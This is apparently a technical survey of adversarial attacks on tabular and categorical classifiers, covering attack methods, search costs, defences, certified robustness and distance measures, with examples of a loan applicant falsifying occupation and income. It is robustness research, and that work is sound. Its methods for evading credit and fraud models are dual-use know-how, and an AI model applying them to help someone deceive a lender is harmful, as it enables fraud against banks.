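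This matters more for the high robust accuracies than for the low ones. RLN's score of 0.0% on LCLD shows that numeric changes alone can defeat it, and letting the attacker switch categories too couldn't raise that score. STG scored 53.6%, by far the best result on that dataset, but it might do much worse if the attacker could also change a category such as the purpose of the loan.

STG may rely on different features from the other models, though the evidence is indirect. Djilani and colleagues attacked eight other models on LCLD and then gave the altered records to STG. Its accuracy was 66.0% without an attack and never fell below 59.8% on these records. STG may depend on features that the budget protects, or the other models may have different weaknesses.

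Simonetto and colleagues also tried other budgets on LCLD. The table shows robust accuracy under CAA.

| Model | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 23.8% | 7.9% | 2.2% | 7.1% |
| RLN | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| VIME | 17.0% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| STG | 59.5% | 53.6% | 38.5% | 48.9% |
| TabNet | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

If the one-hot columns hold 0s and 1s, only the largest budget, ε = 5, allows category switches. It allows up to 12 at once, since √(2 × 12) is about 4.9. But four of the five models did better against the attack with ε = 5 than with ε = 1. The attack must have searched the larger space less effectively, as BIM did in TabAttackBench, so these figures don't measure how much category switches would help it.

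A direct test would take little compute. If the 28 features in LCLD become 47 columns through one-hot encoding alone, each record has only 47 − 28 = 19 ways to switch one categorical value. Researchers could try each switch the rules allow, then run CAA from each result with the usual numeric budget.

The code's default ℓ∞ budget is stricter still, at 8/255, or eight brightness levels on an 8-bit image. It would also block every switch between one-hot codes of 0s and 1s.

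### Defences and TabularBench

The main defence that Simonetto and colleagues tested is adversarial training, which adds attacked records to the training data. They also combined it with CT-GAN, a neural network that generates synthetic records. The results on LCLD varied greatly.

| Model | Standard training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with CT-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 7.9% | 70.3% | 78.5% |
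| RLN | 0.0% | 63.0% | 54.3% |
| VIME | 2.4% | 10.4% | 76.8% |
| STG | 53.6% | 12.1% | 81.2% |
| TabNet | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

STG's low score after adversarial training has little to do with the attack, because the model detected only 15.6% of the defaults even when it was not attacked. TabNet detected none of them.

Conversely, a useless model can look perfectly robust. The attack starts only from loans that ended in default, so a model that predicted default for every loan would have a robust accuracy of 100%. On WIDS, three of the five models trained with CT-GAN scored 100.0%. They probably predicted death for all or nearly all patients, since the same architectures missed at least 20% of the deaths after standard training.

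*TabularBench* (2024) made CAA the standard test in a larger benchmark. According to Simonetto's thesis, the benchmark covers more than 200 models, trained on five datasets with 14 training methods. Djilani and colleagues reused some of these models and reported the Matthews correlation coefficient alongside accuracy on unaltered records. The coefficient accounts for both classes and is conventionally zero for a model that always gives the same answer, so it can reveal the problem with the 100% scores.

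### Tabular foundation models

Djilani and colleagues also ran CAA on two newer foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL. Developers train these models once on many synthetic tables, and users then supply labelled records as context instead of training a new model. The table compares them with STG and two decision-tree models, XGBoost and random forest. Each cell gives accuracy before and after CAA with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

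| Model | LCLD | URL | WIDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| Random forest | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% | 49.3% → 11.0% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost and much more vulnerable than STG. An attacker may not need access to the foundation models to fool them. On LCLD, records altered to fool VIME lowered TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9% and TabICL's to 8.8%, about as low as direct attacks did.

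As a defence, Djilani and colleagues replaced records in the context with adversarial versions, keeping the correct labels and without changing the model's weights. This raised robust accuracy on LCLD from 9.9% to as much as 41.2%, a larger gain than adversarial training of the weights gave.

The foundation models were also tested with budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Raising the budget from 0.5 to 1 made little difference to accuracy on LCLD and URL, but accuracy on WIDS kept falling. All three budgets are below 1.41, the distance needed to change a category, so the flat results on LCLD don't show that the models would withstand such a change.

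## Attacks that count changed features

The budgets that Simonetto and colleagues gave CAA probably ruled out every category switch. An ℓ0 or Hamming budget, which counts changed features, avoids this problem. With a budget of 1, counted over the original features, the nurse can become a teacher, a carpenter or a driver. But searching for an attack becomes difficult, because there are usually far too many combinations of switches to try.

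### The argument for counting

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for preferring ℓ0 for non-image data. The first is that distances aren't uniform across features of different types, so the other norms "bear no meaningful interpretation". The second is that which features an attacker can change matters more than how far the attacker could push every feature.

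The first reason is convincing for categories but goes too far for tables of rescaled numbers. The second supports a list of editable features more directly than a count. Suppose an applicant can lie about occupation and housing but not about credit history, which the bank looks up. A limit of two changed features would still let the attack change the credit history. An attack therefore needs a list like the one Cartella and colleagues drew up, whether or not it also limits the number of changes.

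Sheatsley and colleagues worked with network traffic (11 features) and phishing websites (10 features). They learned rules from the data, such as which services can run over which protocols, and found that up to 82% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke these rules. They then tried to repair the invalid records by reassigning a limited share of the features, but this often failed for records made by PGD. They suspected the norm was the cause, since PGD works in ℓ∞ and can change every feature at once.

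The Constrained Saliency Projection changes one feature at a time. At each step it picks the feature that does most to raise the target class's score while lowering the scores of the other classes. It still adds a fixed amount to that feature, so it depends on repair to produce valid categories.

They also limited each feature to values already seen in the record's true class. If past denial-of-service attacks had scaled packet rates between 0.75 and 1, an altered attack had to stay in that range. This partly makes up for ℓ0 ignoring the size of numeric changes. If the nurse were likely to default, the nurse could claim an income of $200,000 only when some past defaulter had earned that much, though one unusual defaulter would be enough.

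### The size of the search

Suppose a record has n categorical features with d categories each, and the attack changes exactly ε of them. It can choose the features in C(n, ε) ways, and each chosen feature has d − 1 new values, so the number of candidates is

C(n, ε) × (d − 1)^ε

Greedy search, which keeps the best single change at each step, tries at most (d − 1)(n + (n − 1) + …) candidates, where the sum has one term for each change. The last row of the table has the dimensions of IPS, a dataset of security logs that several of these attacks use.

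| Features | Categories | Changes | All combinations | Greedy search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 | 72,960 | 228 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 4.4 trillion | 4,410 |
| 20 | 1,103 | 5 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 99,180 |

At a million queries a second, the first search would finish almost at once, the second would take 51 days and the third about 800,000 years.

### Knapsacks and greedy search

*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* describes the attacker's task as a knapsack problem, where the aim is to choose the items with the most total value without exceeding a weight limit. In the attack, the items are switches, their value is their effect on the model, and the weight limit is the budget.

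The comparison is a little misleading because every switch has a weight of 1. If each switch also had a fixed effect, the attacker could easily solve the problem by finding the best switch for each feature and making the ε switches with the largest effects. The problem is hard because the effect of one switch can depend on the others.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that the general problem is NP-hard by a reduction from subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. For example, a model might assign a number to each possible switch and approve an application only if the numbers for the switches made add up to exactly 100. Finding a successful attack on this model would mean solving subset sum.

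Greedy search works well when changing more features brings diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. Let f(S) be the highest target-class score the attacker can reach by changing only features in the set S. The function f is submodular if adding a feature to a set raises the score at least as much as adding it to any larger set that contains the first. Lei and colleagues note that f never decreases as S grows, so by a classical theorem, greedy search reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score if f is submodular.

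They proved submodularity, under certain conditions, for two simplified kinds of text classifier: a convolutional network without dropout or a softmax layer, and a recurrent network whose hidden state is a single number. Because most models in use are more complicated, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, turned to weak submodularity, which allows some departure from diminishing returns. A number γ between 0 and 1 measures how close a function is to being submodular. *Navigating the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) uses the same idea, with a second parameter for curvature, to analyse a greedy search over a network's weights. In the worst case for curvature, the guarantee is 1 − e^(−γ), which is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5.

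Greedy search can fail without diminishing returns. Suppose the bank's form also has fields for housing and type of contract, and the model approves applications that score above 0.5. The nurse's application scores 0.30. The best single change raises the score to 0.35 for housing, 0.32 for occupation and 0.31 for contract. Changing both occupation and contract raises it to 0.80, because the model gives high scores to teachers with permanent jobs. With a budget of two changes, greedy search changes housing first. If the second change can then raise the score to at most 0.37, the attack fails, even though changing occupation and contract would have succeeded.

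The guarantee also applies only to the score, so greedy search can meet it without changing the decision. If the best attack reaches 0.75, greedy search might reach only 0.47 and leave the application rejected. Computing f(S) takes a lot of computation because it covers every combination of values for the features in S. A faster search that never revisits its earlier switches doesn't automatically have the same guarantee.

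Several attacks save queries by choosing which features to change before choosing their new values. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) replaces each feature in turn with a fixed reference value, ranks the features by how much this lowers the model's confidence, and then searches for replacements for the top few. Lei and colleagues rank features by gradient size, so they can replace several words in one round and account for how the replacements interact.

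### A probability for each category

A gradient can guide the whole search if the attack adjusts probabilities instead of categories. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with a method called PCAA. The nurse's occupation might start as almost certainly "nurse" and shift during the attack to 10% nurse, 85% teacher and 5% split among the others. PCAA searches for probabilities π that make the model's expected loss high while keeping sampled records unlikely to exceed the budget.

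The number of changes has no useful gradient, so PCAA uses a penalty. If pᵢ is the probability that feature i keeps its original category, the penalised quantity is

−ln p₁ − ln p₂ − … − ln pₙ

and the penalty applies only to the part above a threshold ζ. Xu and colleagues treat this sum as an approximation to the number of changed features. The expected number of changes is actually the sum of the 1 − pᵢ. The two are close when changes are unlikely but differ greatly when a switch is nearly certain:

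| Chance of staying a nurse | Expected changes | Penalised quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 |

The approximation never underestimates the expected number of changes, because −ln p is never less than 1 − p. If the sum is at most ζ, the expected number of changes is too, and the chance of k or more changes is at most ζ/k. But the approximation penalises one very likely change more than several unlikely ones that add up to the same expected number. For the same 2.30, PCAA could give ten features a 21% chance each of changing, which makes about two changes on average. It then depends on chance to sample the right ones.

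The attack works as follows:

1. Draw random noise and combine it with the current probabilities to make a code for each feature. The code has nearly all its weight on one category but changes smoothly with the probabilities. This technique is called Gumbel-softmax.
2. Run the model on these codes and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities, averaged over several draws.
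3. Adjust the probabilities to raise the loss and lower any penalty.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps.
5. Sample 100 records from the final probabilities. If one fools the model and stays within the budget, the attack has succeeded.

Like the simplex method of Kireev and colleagues, this approach gives the model mixtures of categories as input during the search, but the final samples contain exactly one category per feature and need no repair.

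Xu and colleagues tested PCAA on three datasets. IPS has 242,467 records of 20 log entries each. AG's News contains news articles, and the attack could replace each token with any of 70 substitutes. Splice contains 3,190 gene fragments of 60 positions, with 5 possible values at each position. The table gives the success rates and average running times of PCAA and two greedy attacks. Both greedy attacks choose the features first, one by testing changes and the other by using gradients.

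| Dataset | Budget | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy | PCAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPS | 1 | 66.1% (35 s) | 41.5% (2.1 s) | 67.6% (14 s) |
| | 3 | 79.4% (40 s) | 70.8% (2.9 s) | 88.4% (13 s) |
| | 5 | 91.2% (43 s) | 82.4% (4.6 s) | 96.6% (15 s) |
| AG's News | 1 | 41.2% (15 s) | 32.4% (0.4 s) | 46.3% (16 s) |
| | 3 | 66.3% (16 s) | 56.1% (0.5 s) | 76.7% (19 s) |
| | 5 | 86.6% (16 s) | 72.3% (0.9 s) | 90.2% (17 s) |
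| Splice | 1 | 72.1% (0.9 s) | 61.7% (0.03 s) | 72.1% (3.3 s) |
| | 3 | 78.2% (0.9 s) | 70.3% (0.03 s) | 86.1% (3.2 s) |
| | 5 | 83.7% (0.9 s) | 80.5% (0.04 s) | 92.9% (3.0 s) |

PCAA beat ordinary greedy search by at most about 10 percentage points. It was faster than greedy search on IPS, where each feature has over a thousand categories, but slower on Splice, where each has five. PCAA was much faster than exhaustive search. On IPS, trying every combination of values in the two most influential features took 2,028 seconds per record, and with three features it took over 10 hours.

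PCAA's 5-point lead over the greedy attack on AG's News is odd for a budget of 1. A search that tries every change to a single feature should find almost any that works, so PCAA should have had no real advantage. Its lead suggests that the greedy attack didn't try them all, perhaps because it had already settled on one feature.

PCAA can also attack many records at once, which makes it practical for adversarial training. When Xu and colleagues raised ζ from 0.1 to 0.4 in training on film reviews, PCAA's success rate against one network fell from 40.2% to 36.9%, while the network's error on unaltered reviews rose from 16.1% to 18.4%. The success rate of another attack, which evolves its changes over generations, fell further, from 37.5% to 26.3%.

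### M-Attack and mixed records

None of those datasets mixes numbers with categories. M-Attack, which has the same first author, extends the method to tables that do. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Generating Adversarial Examples on Mixed-type Data*, give it separate budgets for the two kinds of feature:

‖x′ₙ − xₙ‖₁ ≤ ε₁ and ‖x′꜀ − x꜀‖₀ ≤ ε₂

where xₙ holds the numeric features and x꜀ the categorical ones. With ε₁ = 0.1 and ε₂ = 1, the nurse could add $20,000 to the stated income and also become a teacher. Nobody has to decide how much income a change of occupation is worth, which one-hot encoding settles by accident. But someone does have to choose two budgets, and a model may be robust under one pair and fail under another.

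At each step, M-Attack updates the numeric features and the category probabilities together. The numeric update puts the whole step into the feature with the steepest gradient, then projects the result back into the ℓ1 budget. This tends to change few numeric features. Joint updates can also find combinations that might be missed by attacking each type of feature separately, such as a higher income that helps the attack only if the occupation also changes.

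A third term discourages implausible records. It is a Mahalanobis distance between the altered record and the original, computed over the numeric features and the one-hot columns. With the full covariance matrix, and with occupation uncorrelated with the other features, a switch between occupations held by shares p and q of applicants would add

1/p + 1/q

With the earlier shares of 40% nurses, 40% teachers, 19% carpenters and 1% drivers, switching from nurse to teacher would add 5, and switching from nurse to driver would add 102.5.

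M-Attack, however, keeps only the directions in which the data vary most, because the full matrix has no inverse. This could undo the penalty, since rare categories vary little and their directions are among the first dropped. If the calculation dropped the least variable of the three directions in the occupation columns, the switch to driver would add only about 2, less than the switch to teacher. The effect in practice depends on how many directions the attack keeps.

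The experiments used a small neural network and three datasets: card transactions from IEEE-CIS (108 numeric and 32 categorical features), loans from Home Credit (73 and 28) and online advertising from Criteo (13 and 7). Xu and colleagues left out every categorical feature with more than 50 categories. They compared M-Attack with two-stage attacks that ran ℓ1 PGD on the numeric features and then searched the categorical ones, either greedily or exhaustively within the most influential features.

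An attack counted as successful only if it fooled the model and passed a detector of unusual records. M-Attack succeeded more often than the two-stage attacks on IEEE-CIS and Criteo. On Home Credit, all the attacks had high success rates. The two-stage attack with greedy search was faster, but M-Attack's running time didn't grow with ε₂. At similar Mahalanobis distances, M-Attack also produced the highest average loss.

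The detector rejected any record whose likelihood fell below the 10th percentile of genuine records, so it would also reject about a tenth of honest applicants, which few banks would accept. A more lenient detector would presumably let more attacks of every kind through.

### Slot machines and later searches

FEAT, the attack in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, treats choosing which features to modify as a multi-armed bandit problem. It ranks the features by gradient, keeps the top few, and repeatedly chooses one to modify, using a score that adds the feature's average reward so far to a bonus for features it has rarely tried. The reward is the model's confidence in a wrong class minus its confidence in the right one, plus a constant. After a set number of rounds, FEAT ranks the features again.

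*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs* experimentally compares FEAT with a greedy search that tests each new feature together with every subset of the features already changed. The computation this search needs roughly doubles with each change.

| Dataset | Budget | Greedy search: success, queries, time | FEAT: success, queries, time |
|---|---|---|---|
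| Yelp reviews | 6 | 97%, 24,000, 0.52 s | 97%, 887, 0.14 s |
| IPS | 5 | 80%, 37,000, 136 s | 92%, 111, 0.28 s |
| Windows malware | 14 | 88%, 213,256, 435 s | 91%, 5,923, 2.89 s |
| Health records | 6 | 84%, 58,000, 482 s | 94%, 20, 0.35 s |

FEAT searches less thoroughly than greedy search but succeeded more often. Each attack had a limit of 1,000 seconds per record, so greedy search may have run out of time on the slower datasets. FEAT also uses gradients, while this greedy search uses only the model's confidence scores. A version of greedy search that used gradients to narrow the choice reached 94% on the health records with 35 queries, close to FEAT's result.

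FEAT's theoretical guarantee is limited. It bounds the regret, which is the reward FEAT loses by not always choosing the best single feature, but this is only weak evidence that FEAT finds the best combination of features. The guarantee also assumes that each feature's rewards stay stable, whereas every modification can change the effect of the next. The researchers restart the search often to limit this problem, but acknowledge that they have no proof that restarting works.

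The main attack in *CaFA* (2025) bounds the change to ordered features in a standardised ℓ∞ norm. For categorical features, it sums the gradients over the steps and chooses the category with the largest total. Since this can alter many features, a further version reduces the number changed, without setting a fixed budget. It adapts the ℓ0 attack of Carlini and Wagner, freezing one feature at a time until it can make no more progress.

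### Certificates

A certificate proves that no change within a stated budget can alter a model's prediction for a record, whereas a failed attack leaves open the possibility that a better search might have succeeded. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) provides certificates for Hamming budgets using randomised smoothing, which runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a record and returns the most common prediction.

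Randomised ablation, introduced by Levine and Feizi in 2019, gives the model random subsets of the features, hides the rest, and counts each prediction as a vote. Suppose a bank's model receives 3 of an application's 14 features at a time. One false answer appears in 3/14 of the subsets, or 21%, so it can change at most 21% of the votes. If "reject" wins more than about 71% of the votes, no single false answer can overturn it. At least one of two false answers appears in 40% of the subsets, so withstanding both takes about 90% of the votes. With three false answers, the share rises to 55%, and even a unanimous vote isn't guaranteed to hold. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) extends the method from a model's first choice to its top k.

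*Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) replaces categories at random, without using a distance between one occupation and another. In the method's simplest form, all the other categories are equally likely to be chosen, and the number of cases needed to compute a certificate depends on the budget but not on the number of categories. For the same budget, a dataset like IPS, with 1,103 values per feature, would therefore need no more cases than one with five.

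*(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) provided the first certificates for tables that cover numeric and categorical features together. A decision stump is a tree that splits on a single feature, and an ensemble averages many stumps, so each categorical feature contributes to the score independently of the other features. This is the easy case of the knapsack problem, because the worst attack with r changes combines the r most damaging switches, and greedy search finds it exactly. For numeric features, the method computes the exact effect of adding random noise instead of estimating it from samples.

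The table gives the share of records for which the model was provably correct, with the two classes weighted equally. Adult has 8 categorical features and Credit has 7.

| Categorical changes | Adult, ℓ2 budget 0 | Adult, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | Credit, ℓ2 budget 0 | Credit, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 67.3% |
| 1 | 66.0% | 53.9% | 52.7% | 41.7% |
| 2 | 51.4% | 37.5% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
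| 3 | 36.7% | 24.1% | 13.6% | 7.8% |

A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% in every row. On Credit, a single switch brought the tested model almost down to that level, and on Adult two switches did. The calculation for categorical changes is exact, so the low figures are not due to a loose proof.

These results also show that a fixed conversion between switches and numeric changes can work poorly. On Adult, one switch did about as much damage as an ℓ2 budget between 0.5 and 0.75. On Credit, it did slightly more than an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, which left 53.4%. One-hot encoding would give a switch a length of 1.41 on both datasets.

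Using categorical features nevertheless helped against numeric attacks. On Adult, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.75, a model that used only numeric features was provably correct on 27.4% of records. A model that also used categorical features was provably correct on 63.3% if the attacker changed only numeric features, and on 29.3% if the attacker also changed two categorical features.

Certification is NP-hard for more general models, as Bao, Han and colleagues note in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, but they show that greedy exploration can still provide it under a mild smoothness condition. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid the search during training by penalising models that depend too heavily on particular categorical features. The penalty raised accuracy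 under attack by about 0.4 to 12.2 percentage points on average over earlier methods, but it doesn't prove robustness for individual records.

### Trivial and drastic switches

The main objection to counting is that it treats all switches alike. Xu and colleagues, in their work on M-Attack, give the example of an 18-year-old loan applicant whose family status changes from "child" to "parent". A loan officer would probably question this but might not notice the same edit for a 35-year-old, yet both count as one change. Any distance based only on category names has this problem, as the proof for the four occupations showed, so a solution needs other information.

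One option is to keep counting changed features but restrict which changes are allowed. When Xu and colleagues attacked film reviews with PCAA, they allowed only synonyms that kept the grammar correct. This works well for text because lists of synonyms exist. A bank would have to write its own list of interchangeable occupations, and the list would reduce similarity, which is a matter of degree, to a yes-or-no decision. If the list included "nurse" to "teacher" but not "nurse" to "driver", the first switch would count as one change and the second would not be allowed.

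Sheatsley and colleagues limit each feature to the values seen in each class. These limits are easier to produce because they come from the data, but they apply to one feature at a time. If past defaulters include some 18-year-olds and some parents, an 18-year-old parent is allowed. Rules that link features can reject such combinations, and enforcing such rules raised the accuracy of one of their models under attack by 34%.

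The count also depends on how a table divides its information. The Adult dataset stores education twice, once as a category and once as a number, so falsifying education consistently takes two changes, while falsifying occupation takes one. He et al. (2024) warned that counts are comparable only within a dataset. Three changes are a large share of Adult's 14 features but a tiny share of the 5,000 in the Windows malware data.

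Counting changed features treats drastic and trivial switches alike, which matters more for attacks than for certificates. A certificate for one change covers both kinds of switch, so treating them alike doesn't weaken it. A successful attack with a budget of 1 is harder to interpret, because the change could be plausible or absurd, and someone has to look at the altered records to tell which.

But requiring a certificate can keep a model from using good evidence. Suppose two applicants differ only in whether they have defaulted before. A model that is provably robust to any change to one feature at both records must give them the same answer, even if a past default is the best evidence the bank has. Lowering the budget doesn't help, because one feature is already the smallest budget that allows any change.

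## Gower's coefficient and distances estimated from data

Counting changed features assigns the same distance to a $1 raise as to a $150,000 raise. *A General Coefficient of Similarity and Some of Its Properties* (Gower, 1971) proposed a measure that avoids this problem. It compares specimens that have both measurements, such as length, and unordered properties, such as colour. However, the measure assigns the same distance to every change of category. Other researchers have used statistics from the data to assign larger distances to some category changes than others, but those statistics don't always suit attacks.

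### Gower's coefficient

Gower's coefficient is a similarity between 0 and 1. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance, which is a weighted average over the features:

d(x, x′) = Σ wₖdₖ / Σ wₖ

The weights wₖ are usually all 1. For a numeric feature, dₖ is the size of the change divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, dₖ is 0 if the categories match and 1 if they differ.

Suppose the nurse raises the stated income from $48,000 to $58,000, reports 1 dependant instead of 2 and claims to be a teacher.

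| Feature | Change | dₖ |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $10,000 out of $200,000 | 0.05 |
| Dependants | 1 out of 5 | 0.2 |
| Home ownership | None | 0 |
| Occupation | Nurse to teacher | 1 |

The distance is 1.25/4, or about 0.31, and the occupation accounts for 80% of it. With equal weights, switching a category always adds as much distance as moving a numeric feature across its whole range. The nurse already earns $48,000, so no change to income alone could add as much distance as changing the occupation to teacher.

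Gower's distance is the ℓ1 distance between one-hot encoded records, with each one-hot column halved and the total divided by the number of features.

Weights change how much each feature counts relative to the others. If occupation has a weight of 0.2 and the other three features have a weight of 1, becoming a teacher or a driver adds 0.2/3.2 to the distance, as much as a raise of $40,000. Gower found it easy to include weights but harder to decide on "a rational set" of them, and *Mixed-type Distance Shrinkage and Selection for Clustering via Kernel Metric Learning* (2023) warns that results can vary with the user's choice.

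Some details of the coefficient would matter in an attack:

- **Outliers.** Wilson and Martinez, in *Improved Heterogeneous Distance Functions*, point out that one extreme value can stretch a range and shrink every ordinary difference. If the bank took its range from the data and one applicant earned $2 million, a raise of $20,000 would count as 0.01 instead of 0.1, while a switch would still count as 1.
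- **Missing values.** Gower leaves a feature out of the average if either record lacks it, so an applicant could leave the occupation blank at no cost. Wilson and Martinez give a missing value the maximum distance of 1, which is safer here.
- **Shared absences.** Gower also offers a rule that skips a yes/no feature when both answers are "no". Under that rule, switching occupation would cost 1/4 for a nurse who owns a home and 1/3 for one who doesn't. Treating the two answers as ordinary categories avoids this.

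### Giving switches different lengths

Gower allowed weights to depend on the two values being compared, and mentioned proposals to derive such weights from how common each value is. In *Similarity Measures for Categorical Data*, Chandola, Boriah and Kumar (2007) tested how well 14 measures that use this kind of information find outliers. No measure was best on every problem.

Two of the measures treat rare categories in opposite ways. If f(a) of N records have category a, the distances between two different categories are

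occurrence frequency (OF): ln(N/f(a)) × ln(N/f(b))

inverse occurrence frequency (IOF): ln f(a) × ln f(b)

OF makes switches between rare categories long, while IOF makes them short. (Chandola and colleagues convert each distance d to a similarity, 1/(1 + d).)

The value difference metric compares outcomes instead. Stanfill and Waltz introduced it in 1986 for classifying a new case by finding similar past ones. Without their weights, the distance is

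d(a, b) = Σ |P(c | a) − P(c | b)|^q

where the sum runs over the outcomes c, P(c | a) is the share of records in category a with outcome c, and q is usually 1 or 2. Cost and Salzberg dropped a weight from the original formula in 1993. As *SMOTE* (2011), a paper on creating synthetic records for rare classes, explains, this made the distance from a to b equal to the distance from b to a. Their program, PEBLS, used q = 1, according to *Exemplar-Based Word Sense Disambiguation*.

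Suppose the bank has 10,000 past applicants, including 4,000 nurses, 4,000 teachers and 100 drivers. Of these, 160 nurses (4%), 120 teachers (3%) and 13 drivers (13%) defaulted. With q = 1, the value difference between nurse and driver is

|0.04 − 0.13| + |0.96 − 0.87| = 0.18

The table compares the three measures. Only the numbers within a column are comparable.

| Pair | OF | IOF | Value difference |
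|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse and teacher | 0.84 | 68.8 | 0.02 |
| Nurse and driver | 4.22 | 38.2 | 0.18 |
| Teacher and driver | 4.22 | 38.2 | 0.20 |

OF and the value difference metric both put nurses closer to teachers than to drivers, but for unrelated reasons. IOF reverses the order.

The value difference metric works well for its original purpose, nearest-neighbour classification. When Wilson and Martinez combined it with a scaled numeric distance, average accuracy on 35 datasets with categorical features was 83.4%, compared with 80.1% for a distance that counts every mismatch as 1 and 79.4% for ordinary Euclidean distance.

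### Fitness for attacks

IOF is a poor choice for an attack budget because a nurse uses less of the budget by claiming a rare occupation than a common one. It also depends on sample size. The nurse-teacher distance is 1.8 times the nurse-driver distance with 10,000 applicants, but 2.6 times with 1,000 applicants in the same proportions.

OF is more sensible, since a rare occupation may attract attention. But it fails when one category dominates. If 99% of applicants were nurses and 1% were drivers, the distance between the two would be only 0.05, so changing a nurse's occupation to the rarest one would count as a very small perturbation.

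A more basic problem with the value difference metric is that the shortest switches between categories are those least likely to change a prediction. The metric puts two categories close together when their outcomes are similar, and an accurate model will usually treat such categories similarly too.

Suppose a model estimates risk by adding the occupation's default rate to an amount that depends on the other features. With two outcomes and q = 1, a switch of length d changes the estimate by d/2. A budget of 0.02 allows an applicant to change their reported occupation from nurse to teacher, which lowers the estimated risk by 1 percentage point. It excludes a switch from driver to nurse, which would lower the estimate by 9 points. The model would look robust mainly because the budget excluded the most effective switches.

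There is still a reasonable argument for such a budget. A model that approves teachers and rejects otherwise identical nurses is hard to defend, so a successful attack within a small budget probably reveals a real fault. *Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* uses its outcome-based distance in roughly this way. It assumes that switching between categories with similar outcomes should affect a prediction less, but it makes random changes instead of searching for the worst one.

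This argument works better for testing a model's stability than for testing its resistance to lies. Approving a driver who claims to be a teacher is still an error, however much the two default rates differ. Default rates also don't measure how easily an officer would spot the lie or what it would cost the applicant. Kireev and colleagues use that cost as the budget instead.

Average outcomes can also hide large differences. Suppose nurses and teachers had the same default rate overall, but among people on temporary contracts, teachers defaulted far more often. The value difference between the two occupations would be 0, yet switching between them could reverse a good model's decision about a temporary worker.

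The estimates are unreliable for rare categories. With 13 defaults among 100 drivers, the standard error of the default rate is about 3.4 percentage points, more than three times the gap between nurses and teachers. An occupation with no past applicants has no default rate, so Wilson and Martinez set all its outcome shares to 0. With q = 1, this puts it at distance 1 from every known occupation.

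### The exchange rate with numeric features

An attack on mixed-type data also has to compare category switches with numeric changes. Wilson and Martinez divide a numeric change by four standard deviations, and use the square root of the value difference with q = 2 for categories. If income has a standard deviation of $20,000, as before, the results differ enormously from Gower's:

| Switch | Equivalent raise, Gower | Equivalent raise, Wilson and Martinez |
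|---|---|---|
| Nurse to teacher | $200,000 | $1,100 |
| Nurse to driver | $200,000 | $10,200 |

The second column of amounts is low because most applicants repay whatever their job, so any two occupations have fairly similar default rates. The amounts would also be low for fraud, which is even rarer than default.

*Assessing Robustness of Machine Learning Models using Covariate Perturbations* avoids this by rescaling each feature so that its most different pair of categories is at distance 1. But this can exaggerate small differences. Applying the rule to the default rates it reports for credit card customers in Taiwan gives these distances:

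| Switch | Default rates | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| University to high school | 23.5% and 25.6% | 0.12 |
| University to graduate school | 23.5% and 19.7% | 0.21 |
| Married to single | 23.5% and 21.2% | 0.97 |

The last switch is more than four times as long as the second, although the gap in default rates is smaller. The main comparison of models used a total distance budget of 0.6 for education, marital status and sex. Sex has two categories in these data, so changing it always has a distance of 1. With that budget, the test could never change a customer's sex or turn a married customer into a single one.

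Distances can also come from features other than the outcome. *Unbiased mixed variables distance* describes the total variance distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two categories' distributions over a second categorical feature. If 80% of nurses, 90% of teachers and 10% of drivers had degrees, nurse would be 0.1 from teacher and 0.7 from driver. These distances may be closer to what a loan officer would notice, because a driver's education would often look odd on a nurse's application. They depend on the second feature, though, and a feature unrelated to occupation would put all occupations at distance 0.

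### Searches that can use these distances

Once a record is complete, computing any of these distances only requires looking up the old and new categories in a table. Any search that proposes whole records and then checks them can use such a table.

Gower's distance is easiest to use in a genetic search. In *TabularBench*, MOEVA, the evolutionary half of CAA, doesn't need the derivative of the distance, so a user could replace ℓ2 with Gower's distance. CAPGD, the gradient half, needs a new projection for each distance.

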